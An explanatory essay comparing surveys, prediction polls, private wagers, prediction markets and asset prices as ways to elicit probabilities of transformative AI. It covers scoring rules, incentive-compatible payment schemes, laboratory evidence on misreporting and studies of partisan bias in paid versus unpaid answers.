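# Bets and surveys as ways to elicit probabilities of transformative AI

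## What is compared when a bet is set against a survey answer?

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (TAI), meaning AI that would change the economy or human prospects about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually take the form of a probability, such as a 50% chance by a given year. TAI has never existed, so forecasters can't calculate this probability from past cases and have to rely on what people believe. Researchers can ask people directly, as surveys of AI scientists do, or infer their beliefs from wagers, prediction markets and the prices of shares and bonds. The two approaches often give different numbers, and the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how each number was produced.

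### Credences and five ways to get at them

People believe some things more strongly than others. An engineer may be nearly certain that her firm will exist next year but much less sure that a machine will be doing her job by 2035. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a degree of belief, or credence (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Having a credence of 0.6 in a claim means considering it 60% likely.

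Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, argued that the odds a person will accept on a bet measure how strongly they believe a claim. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined a degree of belief as the rate at which someone would bet. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum points out that people bet inconsistently over time, and that de Finetti's definition then yields no particular credence. It seems safer to treat a bet as evidence of a credence, which other evidence can outweigh.

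Five formats matter for AI.

| Format | Who answers | What an error costs them | How many answers become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid survey | People the organisers invite, often AI researchers | Nothing | Organisers take a median or mean |
| Prediction poll | Volunteers, sometimes with a proven record | Score and rank, sometimes a prize | Organisers apply a formula, often a weighted average |
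| Private wager | Two people who disagree | The stake | They do not; the agreed odds lie between two credences |
| Prediction market | Anyone with an account who thinks the price is wrong | Money, or play money | Trading produces a price |
| Asset price | Investors, who weigh AI among many other things | Capital | Trading produces a price, and an analyst must infer the probability |

Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers belongs in the first row. A respondent who is badly wrong about a date decades away pays nothing and may never learn of the error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses the survey at length. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND staff checked it.

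In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities, revise them as news comes in and receive an accuracy score once the question settles. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) examines a large tournament of this type that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters received a flat gift certificate for taking part. Accurate forecasters also earned a place on a leaderboard, and the top 2% were invited to join an elite group of "superforecasters". According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the public websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open also score forecasters and let them build a reputation.

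A private wager needs only two people and an agreed test. Suppose Anna puts up $60 against Ben's $40 that some AI system will pass the test by 2030. If both care only about expected money, we can infer that Anna's credence is at least 60% and Ben's is at most 60%, but not the exact value of either.

A prediction market lets many people make the same bet. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Prediction markets usually run as a continuous double auction, in which traders post bids and offers to one another and the latest trade sets the price. This works poorly when few people trade, so some markets use a logarithmic market scoring rule, under which an automated market maker always quotes a price and changes it with every purchase. In the tournament's markets of this type, a winning share paid $100 in play money, and buying 100 shares in a new question moved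 the price from $50 to $59.87.

Asset prices are the least direct of the five. Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment in AI as informed bets by people with something to lose. That is fair, but people who buy a chipmaker's shares also consider competitors, interest rates and next quarter's orders, and they are not answering a question about TAI.

### How 60 cents becomes 60%

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 60 cents. A trader whose credence is 70% values the contract at 70 cents and expects to gain 10 cents by buying. A trader at 50% expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the orders balance, so the price ends up somewhere among the traders' credences.

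The price in a prediction market can be far from the traders' average credence. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) considered risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected money and so stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their credence. At a price of 60 cents, a buyer needs $60 to take one side of 100 contracts, and a seller needs $40 to take the other. If all traders have equal budgets, the market clears when there are three buyers for every two sellers. We can then infer from the price that 60% of traders hold credences above 60%, but not what the average credence is. It could be anywhere from about 36%, if the buyers' credences are all just above 60% and the sellers' are zero, to about 84%, if the buyers are certain and the sellers' credences are just below 60%.

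Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier version of this argument by working out when the price does equal the mean credence. Their conditions are that no trader is big enough to move the price, that wealth is unrelated to belief, that nobody uses the contract as insurance against the event, and that traders have logarithmic utility, so that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. A trader with wealth w and credence q, facing price p, then buys

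x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and sells if x is negative. Give the 70% trader and the 50% trader $1,000 each. At 60 cents the first wants to buy about 417 contracts and the second wants to sell about 417, so the market clears at exactly the average of their credences. Now give the optimist $3,000. The price that clears the market rises to 65 cents, although nobody has changed their mind. Where wealth and belief go together, the price is an average of credences weighted by wealth.

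Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested how much these conditions matter by trying other attitudes to risk. The price usually stayed within about a percentage point of the mean credence when credences spanned ten points. The gap grew as beliefs spread out, and it was widest for prices near zero or one. This is less reassuring for AI than for elections, because experts' beliefs about AI can differ widely. In a 2025 expert survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

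The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the dispute missed the point. In a 2004 Marginal Revolution blog post, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, he answered that advocates of these markets claim only that the price predicts events well, which it can do without matching the average belief. He is right about elections, where hundreds of settled contracts can support the claim. A contract on the arrival of TAI has no such record, so reading its price as a probability depends much more on the assumptions. Some of these are easy to miss: the loser will pay, waiting for settlement costs nothing, and a dollar is worth as much if the event happens as if it does not.

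### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance. If it happens, her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, her score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. This version runs from 0 to 1. The original version from 1950 adds the squared error on the opposite outcome, to which she gave 30%, so the same forecasts score 0.18 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both versions are in use, and a reader who confuses them can easily misread a comparison. For example, a score of 0.20 is mediocre on the first scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.25, but good on the second, where it scores 0.50. On either scale, a forecaster minimises her expected score by stating her true credence, which makes the Brier score a "proper scoring rule".

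Calibration is only one part of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated without showing which days are more likely to be wet. Atanasov and colleagues measured these two qualities separately in their tournament data. The elite and ordinary prediction polls had nearly the same calibration error (0.009 and 0.008), but the elite polls had a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary polls, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The elite forecasters were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

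Checking either quality requires many questions whose answers are already known. The arrival of transformative AI is a single event, and Sarma and colleagues note that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

### TAI, AGI and the rules that decide a question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, while transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues trace the term TAI to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AGI could exist inside one company well before any such change appears in the statistics. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity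 gains, although software spreads faster than electrical wiring.

Small differences in wording can change survey answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 69 years earlier than the median date for "full automation of labor", although the two sound similar. Sarma and colleagues also define the first phrase inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much less demanding standard.

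A survey can leave a phrase like "transformative AI" loosely defined, but a bet needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it counts as Yes or No, because somebody has to pay. The rules have to name something a referee can check, such as a test score or a published statistic, and they nearly always cover less than the idea that originally interested people. Sarma and colleagues infer that market dates are probably earlier than survey dates for this reason alone, since narrower criteria are easier to meet. That is plausible as a tendency, but a contract that also requires feats of robotics could produce a later date than a survey does.

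### Cheap talk and mixed motives

Many economists distrust surveys because respondents lose nothing by what they say. Someone who announces that AGI is three years away may gain attention, but if asked to bet $1,000 at odds matching that claim, they might make a weaker one. *A Prediction Market for Toxic Assets Prices* (2009), a proposal for pricing bad loans in a bank rescue, says a main advantage of markets over surveys is that traders profit by revealing what they believe and by learning more.

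According to the same proposal, though, traders can gain by moving a price once officials act on it. People also bet for reasons that have little to do with belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention the desire for "action" and loyalty to a team, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that people with money in AI companies might trade to influence the public story about timelines. Survey respondents with nothing to win or lose have no financial reason to misstate their beliefs.

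Defenders of markets reply that prices can be accurate even when some traders are partisan or try to manipulate them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that many traders in election markets let their preferences influence their trades, but the price stays accurate because less partisan traders set it at the margin. Attempts at manipulation can even improve accuracy by attracting informed traders who profit from correcting them. But this requires people willing to make the correction. On Manifold, randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, and shifted them more where fewer people traded. Low volume can also be a problem in real-money markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that accuracy suffered in Kalshi's 2024 markets on individual House districts, which ran for six days at low volume. Stakes seem to keep a price accurate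 when traders can make enough money by correcting it, and whether they can has to be checked for each market on AI.

### Incentive, aggregation and selection

Neither intuition is easy to test. A market's stakes give people an incentive to be accurate, but a market also combines their answers in its own way (aggregation) and attracts a particular group of people (selection). When a market beats a survey, any of these differences could be the cause.

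In some famous comparisons, the bettors and the survey respondents answered different questions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) recounts a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 opinion polls from five US presidential elections, in which the markets were closer to the election result 74% of the time. Those polls asked people how they would vote, not how likely each candidate was to win, so the comparison provides little evidence about how markets compare with stated probabilities.

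Random assignment removes the problem of selection. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment within the same intelligence-agency tournament that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls' forecasts. But polls in which forecasters worked in teams beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and proven forecasters and then recalibrated the result. Comparing market prices only with the simple means could therefore lead a reader to credit the market's incentives with an advantage that a better way of combining the poll forecasts can reverse.

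Who makes the forecasts can matter more than whether they use a market or a poll. Atanasov and colleagues later compared elite and ordinary crowds in both systems on 136 questions. Elite crowds, though less than a third the size, had Brier scores about 21% lower. The difference between markets and polls was a third as large and not statistically significant. Even a plain average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the full weighting formula applied to the ordinary crowd. The market-poll comparison has flaws, since most elite forecasters stayed in the system they already knew or chose one, and members of poll teams could talk to one another while traders worked alone. It also doesn't test cash stakes, because the markets used play money. *Crowds Believe in You* cites mixed earlier findings on whether real money helps. Play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money ones,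 but real money improved accuracy on other events.

Comparisons about AI usually mix differences in incentives, respondents, dates and definitions. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 from researchers surveyed in 2023 and a Metaculus median of about 2033 in early 2026. The researchers were unpaid and unscored, while the Metaculus forecasters were self-selected and competed for reputation. The forecasters also answered more than two years later and under a different definition, so the gap of about 14 years cannot be attributed to incentives.

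## When does a payment make truthful reporting the best choice?

The effect of a payment is easiest to work out for one person answering one question. Economists call a payment scheme incentive-compatible if people do best under it by reporting their true credence. An ordinary bet is not incentive-compatible. Several more elaborate schemes are, given certain assumptions about what people want, but in laboratory experiments people often don't give the answer that is best in theory.

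### Betting quotients

De Finetti's definition of credence as a betting rate only helps if people quote their real rate. One way to encourage this is to have them name a price before they know which side of the bet they will get. Suppose Anna, whose credence in some event is 80%, names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. This price is her betting quotient. Ben then decides whether to buy such a ticket from her or sell her one. If she names 70 cents, he can buy a ticket for 10 cents less than she thinks it is worth, and if she names 90 cents, he can sell her one for 10 cents more. She can rule out an expected loss only by naming 80 cents, because she then expects to break even whichever he chooses.

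Anna may want to make money, though, and an honest price earns her nothing on average. Suppose she knows that Ben's credence is 60%. She can name 61 cents, expect Ben to sell, and get a ticket she values at 80 cents for 19 cents less. Shading pays even if she knows nothing about Ben. Say she considers his credence equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and thinks it tells her nothing about the event. If she names a price x and her own credence is q, Ben buys with probability 1 − x and sells with probability x, so her expected profit is

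(x − q)(1 − x) + (q − x)x = (x − q)(1 − 2x).

Anna earns the most on average by naming a price halfway between her credence and 50%. With a credence of 80%, she should name 65 cents, which earns her 4.5 cents on average. Her price now reflects her guess about Ben as well as her belief about the event. Two people negotiating a wager on AI have the same motive to hide the worst odds they would accept.

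Replacing Ben with a random number removes the motive to misreport. Anna names the highest price she would pay, a computer draws a random price between zero and $1, and she buys at the computer's price if it is below hers. Her number affects whether she buys, but not the price she pays. Suppose she values the ticket at 80 cents. If she named 65, she would miss the chance to buy at 70, and if she named 90, she might have to buy at 85, so she should name 80.

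### The quadratic scoring rule

Anna's average profit from naming x, over all the prices the computer might draw, is x − x²/2 if the event happens and −x²/2 if it does not. Apart from scale and a constant she can't influence, these payments match those of the quadratic scoring rule, which pays people according to their Brier score.

Suppose the rule pays $100 times (1 minus the squared error). A forecaster with credence p who reports q receives 100[1 − (1 − q)²] dollars if the event happens and 100(1 − q²) dollars if it does not. Her expected squared error is

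p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the last term, p(1 − p), which comes from her own uncertainty about the event. The term (q − p)² is zero when she reports her true credence and positive otherwise, so truthful reporting maximises her expected payment. In his lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods*, the economist P.J. Healy calls such a rule "strictly proper" because only the truthful report is optimal.

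Squaring the error is essential. Suppose the payment were $100 times (1 minus the plain error). A forecaster with a credence of 80% who reports q would expect 100(0.2 + 0.6q) dollars. This rises with q, so she would maximize her expected payment by reporting 100%. So would anyone with a credence above 50%, while anyone below 50% would do best to report zero.

Healy explains a general test for whether a payment rule is proper, which he credits to Savage and Schervish. The test uses a graph with the forecaster's credence on the horizontal axis and her expected payment on the vertical axis. Each possible report gives a straight line, because the expected payment is a weighted average of two fixed sums. Truthful reporting is best only if each report's line is the highest one at the matching credence, which happens when the lines are tangents to a curve that bends upwards. Any such curve yields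 a proper rule, so there are infinitely many. The logarithmic rule, a well-known example, penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the quadratic rule does. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity under the logarithmic rule, and no experimenter can collect an infinite penalty.

Under the quadratic rule, slightly misreporting a credence costs the forecaster very little. If her credence is 80%, she expects $84 from reporting it honestly, $83 from reporting 70% and $80 from reporting 60%. The expected loss depends only on the distance between her report and her credence, so someone who believes 1% and reports 11% also loses just $1 on average. The difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of transformative AI within a few years could matter a great deal, but the rule gives people little reason to report it accurately.

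### How risk aversion distorts the answer

The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment in dollars. Most people would give up some expected money for a safer payment. Suppose that the forecaster has logarithmic utility, no wealth apart from this payment, and a credence of 80%. She now wants to maximise

0.8 ln(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2 ln(1 − q²),

where the $100 drops out because it only adds a constant. The maximum is at q = 0.695, so her best report is about 70%.

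An honest report of 80% earns her $96 if the event happens and $36 if it does not. Reporting 70% earns her $91 or $51, which is $5 less if the event happens and $15 more if it does not. Her expected payment falls by a dollar, but she values this gamble as much as a certain $81, compared with $79 for the honest report. The distortion is always towards 50%. If her credence were 20%, she would report about 30%, understating her scepticism about AI.

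The distortion nearly disappears if she takes other wealth into account. With $10,000 in savings and the same logarithmic utility, her best report is 79.9%. In theory, few adults should distort their answers over a payment this small. But *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2016) notes that earlier experiments found reports biased towards 50%, and that many people with moderate beliefs answered exactly 50%. The paper shows that both patterns can be explained by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Loss aversion seems a more plausible explanation than ordinary risk aversion, since a report of 50% pays $75 whatever happens and so prevents a disappointing result.

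### Small stakes, corrected reports and lottery tickets

The simplest fix is to make the payments small, on the theory that people are close to risk-neutral over a dollar. This works for the forecaster with savings, but it doesn't help someone with logarithmic utility who considers the payment apart from her other wealth. Cutting every payment by a factor of 100 leaves her best report at about 70%. It also cuts the penalty for a ten-point error to one cent.

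Alternatively, researchers can accept distorted reports and correct them. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, developed a correction that also covers people who don't maximise expected utility. It has two steps:

1. Under the quadratic rule, the researchers ask each person about many events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, and record how the reports differ from the truth.
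2. They ask about the event of interest under the same rule and use the record to work backwards. If someone reported 70% for events with an 80% chance, a later report of 70% counts as 80%.

The correction requires many extra questions, and it assumes that a person distorts their answers about AI in the same way as their answers about urns. It is also less precise for people whose answers bunch at 50%. If someone answers 50% whenever the known probability is between 40% and 60%, a later answer of 50% could reflect any belief in that range.

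The third repair changes what the forecaster is playing for. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, proposed paying in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in dollars. Their method works like this:

1. The forecaster reports a probability.
2. Once the event has settled, the experimenter calculates the squared error of the report.
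3. A computer draws a random number between zero and one.
4. The forecaster wins the prize if her squared error is smaller than the random number.

Her chance of winning is therefore 1 minus her squared error. With a credence of 80%, an honest report gives her a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not, or 84% overall. The arithmetic is the same as before, with percentage points in place of dollars. But now she can only win or lose, so if she prefers winning she should maximise her chance of it, regardless of how much less an extra dollar would be worth to her if she were richer.

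Hossain and Okui show that this also holds for many people who violate expected utility theory, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of the prize. The remaining assumption, which Healy considers the weak point, is that the forecaster combines her uncertainty about the event and the computer's random draw into a single probability of winning. Experiments outside belief elicitation give some reason to doubt that people do this. Hossain and Okui mention a 1999 study by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, in which people behaved less like risk-neutral decision makers when they were paid in lottery tickets instead of money.

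Hossain and Okui's own experiment was more encouraging. They showed 153 Japanese undergraduates the exact mix of coloured balls in an urn and asked for the probability of drawing a given colour. Each student answered one paid question under the quadratic rule and one under the binarized rule. The average squared distance from the correct probability was 170 squared percentage points under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule. The typical error, which is the square root of each average, therefore fell from about 13 percentage points to about 10. Hossain and Okui overstate the improvement as 8 points because they take the square root of the difference between the averages. More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule, as the theory predicts. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the comparison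 with some changes and also found an advantage for the binarized rule.

### What happens when people see the payments

The binarized rule does better than the quadratic rule, but people may still misreport their beliefs under it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* by varying how much people knew about their incentives. If the payments encourage truthful answers, people who understand the payments should be at least as truthful as people who don't.

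The experiment took place at the University of Pittsburgh, with about 60 undergraduates in each group. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told participants the probability that it was red, for example 8 in 10. The first task was simply to repeat that probability, so any other answer counted as a false report. Participants in every group could win $8 under the binarized rule, and all were told that the most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning. For each answer they considered, one group also saw their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. Another group saw none of these figures.

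Seeing the figures made people less truthful. In the group that saw them, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in the group that did not. When the correct answer was something other than 50%, the shares were 52.8% and 20.3%. Only 15% of the group with figures gave the correct probability in every round, compared with half of the group without them. False reports in the group with figures were off by 17 points on average and erred more often towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme.

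Danz and colleagues ran three more versions to find out why.

| What participants knew about the payments | False reports, all questions | False reports, correct answer not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Chances of winning for each urn, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
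| Chances of winning for each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Chances revealed after each round: rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Chances revealed after each round: rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The calculator combined the probabilities for participants, which is the step Healy worries about. It reduced false reports and removed the pull towards 50%, but people still made many more errors than the group without figures. So arithmetic seems to be only part of the problem. Some participants were apparently hedging. Several explained afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had chosen. For someone who knows that red has an 80% chance, that choice lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 75%. Risk aversion, measured in separate questions, didn't predict who misreported.

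The participants in the last two rows of the table started out as truthful as the group without figures, but became less truthful as they learned how the rule paid. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the table for forecasting, because practice with a scoring rule may teach people to hedge. However, the participants were students playing for $8, and a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions has more chance to learn that hedging loses points.

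Danz and colleagues also ran a version without the question about beliefs. They offered 162 people the 11 pairs of winning chances that the rule produces and told them how likely each half of a pair was to count. Most people didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the first half had a 20% chance of counting, about half of them chose a more evenly balanced pair than the best one. This suggests that many people don't want what the rule assumes they want, or can't tell which option provides it.

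Repeating a number can seem an odd test of belief, so Danz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people judged their own ability. Participants competed in groups of four at adding two-digit numbers, then estimated their chance of having come first. Women who saw no payment figures rated their chance 15 points lower than men with the same performance. The gap was only 4 points among people who saw the figures, and could easily have been due to chance. An earlier study with a much simpler payment had found a clear gap in confidence, so showing the figures probably hid a real difference.

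The quadratic rule failed the same test. Where the correct answer was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the payment figures, and 25.6% were false when they did not. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson later reviewed many experiments of this type in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers.

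Independent replications provide little evidence so far. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards 50%, but it reanalyses the original data and so can't show whether the effect would appear in new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test at a conference, with questions about the UK National Lottery, but got only eight of the 140 participants he hoped for.

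### Paid methods and simply asking

The main Pittsburgh experiment does not show that unpaid answers are better than paid ones, because everyone in it had a chance to win money. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared five payment methods with an unpaid question by asking players in a simple two-person game for their beliefs. Paid answers were better at predicting what the players themselves then did. But they were no more accurate than unpaid answers, and the probabilities people gave to an event and its opposite came no closer to adding up to 100%. Correcting for risk aversion did bring those totals closer to 100%.

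These results are consistent with each other if payment makes people report a belief closer to the one they act on. That belief can still be wrong, since scoring rules give people a reason to reveal their credences but don't give them information they lack. Danz and colleagues cite Trautmann and van de Kuilen as evidence that paid methods work better than unpaid ones, which is true for predicting behaviour but not for accuracy.

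Complex payments can do harm when nobody is there to explain them. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog summary of an online experiment, reports that participants found the binarized rule and a random-price method harder and slower than an unpaid question. Neither method improved average accuracy, and the binarized rule led to larger errors. This is a second-hand account, but it agrees with the Pittsburgh finding that people have trouble with the binarized rule.

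One response is to keep the payment but hide the formula, and tell respondents that truthful answers maximise their reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this the "intimidation method". It describes a 2011 experiment by Frank and colleagues in which people judged the quality of content more accurately under this method than under a proper scoring rule. The assurance is true for a proper rule, provided that respondents' goals match the rule's assumptions, but it may be false, and therefore deceptive, for some methods that score people without a known outcome. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding even a proper rule. Their concern is justified, because a payment that works only while people don't understand it isn't providing the incentive that the theory describes.

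Healy prefers to change the format of the question to a list of 100 choices. Each choice is between winning $8 if the event happens and winning $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. A person with a credence of 80% should choose the event in every row below 80% and the stated probability in every row above it. The computer then picks one row and pays according to that choice. This works like the random-price ticket, but people only have to make simple comparisons and don't have to combine two kinds of uncertainty. Lying can only give them the option they like less in some of the rows. Danz and colleagues mention one experiment, by Holt and Smith, in which a method of this type did better than its rivals. In the online study, however, a random-price method closely related to Healy's list did no better than an unpaid question.

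Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers. An experimenter can pay people for naming the most likely of several outcomes, or ask only whether their credence is above a threshold such as 30%. Someone whose credence is 80% loses almost no expected payment by reporting 70% instead, but loses much more by choosing the wrong side of a simple bet. The lost precision may matter little to a survey organiser who wants to know whether AI researchers put the chance of AGI by 2030 above or below 10%, but it matters a lot to one who wants an average probability.

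### Forecasters with a stake in the event

All these schemes assume that the forecaster has no stake in the event itself. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when she has one, and they cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover her credence unless the researcher knows her full utility function. This problem arises for an employee with shares in an AI company, and for anyone who expects transformative AI to change how much money is worth to them. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help, because the prize is still worth more in one outcome than in the other.

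Forecasters may also be able to change the outcome. A student paid for accurately predicting her own test score can answer every question wrongly, predict zero and collect the full reward. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines which questions avoid this problem. It calls a question "incentivizable" if some payment makes truthful reporting the best choice without giving people a reason to change the decision the question is about. In a laboratory, researchers can choose questions that meet this condition. This is harder for AI, where some of the best-informed forecasters work at the companies whose releases they would be predicting.

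## Do people answer more honestly when money is at stake?

A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes, whether or not it turns out to be right. An AI researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 but says 40% is being dishonest, even if AGI arrives by then. Experimenters can't observe beliefs directly, so they look for dishonesty by paying some people for accuracy and comparing their answers with everyone else's, or by checking whether people act on what they said. Most of this work concerns American politics and inflation.

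### Partisans and the unemployment rate

When pollsters ask Americans about the economy, supporters of the president's party report better conditions than its opponents do, even on matters of record. Unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, but in 1988 only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. The two sides may have believed different things, or some respondents may have knowingly given answers that favored their party. Prior, Sood and Khanna tried to find out which in *You Cannot be Serious* (2015).

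Two nationally representative surveys, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, each asked five factual questions on subjects such as unemployment and the federal debt. Time limits made it hard to look up the answers. Some respondents, chosen at random, earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 or $2 in 2008. Among partisans who received no payment or other encouragement, 39.6% of answers were errors that suited the respondent's party and 28.1% were errors that went against it, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Among those who could earn money, the bias was 6.1 points. Payment therefore removed nearly half of the bias, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

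Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also found that small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Prior and colleagues put the reduction at slightly more than half. In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. Someone paid only for correct answers has to guess when she has no idea, and her first guess may be her party's line. Paying for "don't know" gives her a reason to admit ignorance. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore guesswork rather than lying or firm belief. A survey that requires every respondent to name a year for AGI may collect similar guesses.

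It is less clear that the payments made people more honest. They may have led some respondents to reveal facts they had been holding back and others to think harder. Prior and colleagues allow for both. Their 2008 survey included a third group, who were not paid for correct answers but were told it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

| 2008 survey, partisans | Errors that suited own party | Correct | Errors that went against own party |
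|---|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Request for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The request reduced bias about as much as the money did, from about 10 points to between 3 and 4. The share of correct answers barely changed, but the errors became more evenly divided between the parties. If people had been hiding facts they knew, the share of correct answers should have risen, so it seems more likely that many were guessing and stopped favouring their own side.

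### Guessing what the researcher will reward

Payment for a correct answer works only if the respondent trusts the researcher to decide what is correct. Suppose a man believes that the government fakes its unemployment figures. If he gives the official figure to earn a $2 reward, the payment has made his answer less honest. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) trace this objection to Adam Berinsky and to Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022). It was a serious problem for their subject, the claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election, because there was no authority that both believers and researchers trusted to settle it.

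Graham and Yair avoided the problem by letting people bet on events that had not happened yet. In November 2020, when Trump was still trying to overturn the result, they asked 932 Republicans who would be president on 21 January. They then offered each a choice of two tickets for a $100 prize draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one that could win only if Biden was. Respondents who wanted the prize did best by picking the outcome they thought more likely, regardless of what they thought the researchers believed. Trump was named by 26.6% in the survey question but chosen by only 20.9% in the ticket draw, so about a fifth of those who predicted a Trump presidency seem not to have meant it.

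The second test found even less insincerity. In July 2021, a rumour was circulating that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Graham and Yair randomly assigned people either to answer a question about it or to choose a ticket for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% of those answering the question predicted his return, and 14.5% of those choosing tickets bet that he would return.

The stakes were lower than they sound, because a ticket was worth only about ten cents on average if each draw had one winner. That may not be enough to stop committed partisans from giving the answer that favors their side. Some answers were probably careless as well. In the July survey, 7.6% of Democrats predicted Trump's return without an incentive and 8.3% bet on it, although few can have had a partisan reason to do either. Still, most people who said fraud had decided the election seem to have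 believed it. An unpaid request for honesty, similar to the one that worked for Prior and colleagues, also had no detectable effect on whether people said so.

Graham has also used bets on the future to study how people rated the economy after a Trump election victory, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Republicans rated the economy more positively than Democrats did, by 0.44 standard deviations without a payment and 0.38 with a $2 incentive. Graham did not count this result as evidence of insincerity.

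A newer experiment, however, found that paying people for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation forecasts by about 70%. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, a preliminary paper, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) collected about 2,000 responses before and after the 2024 presidential election, asking for forecasts of inflation over the next year. Some people received a flat $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on their accuracy. Among those with no accuracy payment, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% before the election to 11.6% after Trump took office. Republicans' average fell from 6.0% to −2.1%, meaning they expected prices to fall.

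Guessing at the researcher's opinion can't easily explain this result, because the payment depended on a future government statistic. Rholes and Wabitsch seem to go too far, though, in concluding that most of the partisan disagreement was "cheap talk", meaning that people reported beliefs they did not hold because they lost no money by doing so. They also cite their earlier work with Drobot, in which similar payments reduced forecast errors and differences between demographic groups. Women, for example, typically report higher inflation expectations than men, and it is hard to see why either would lie about it. If payment narrows gaps like that one, it must do so partly by making people take more care, and the same could be true of the gap between parties.

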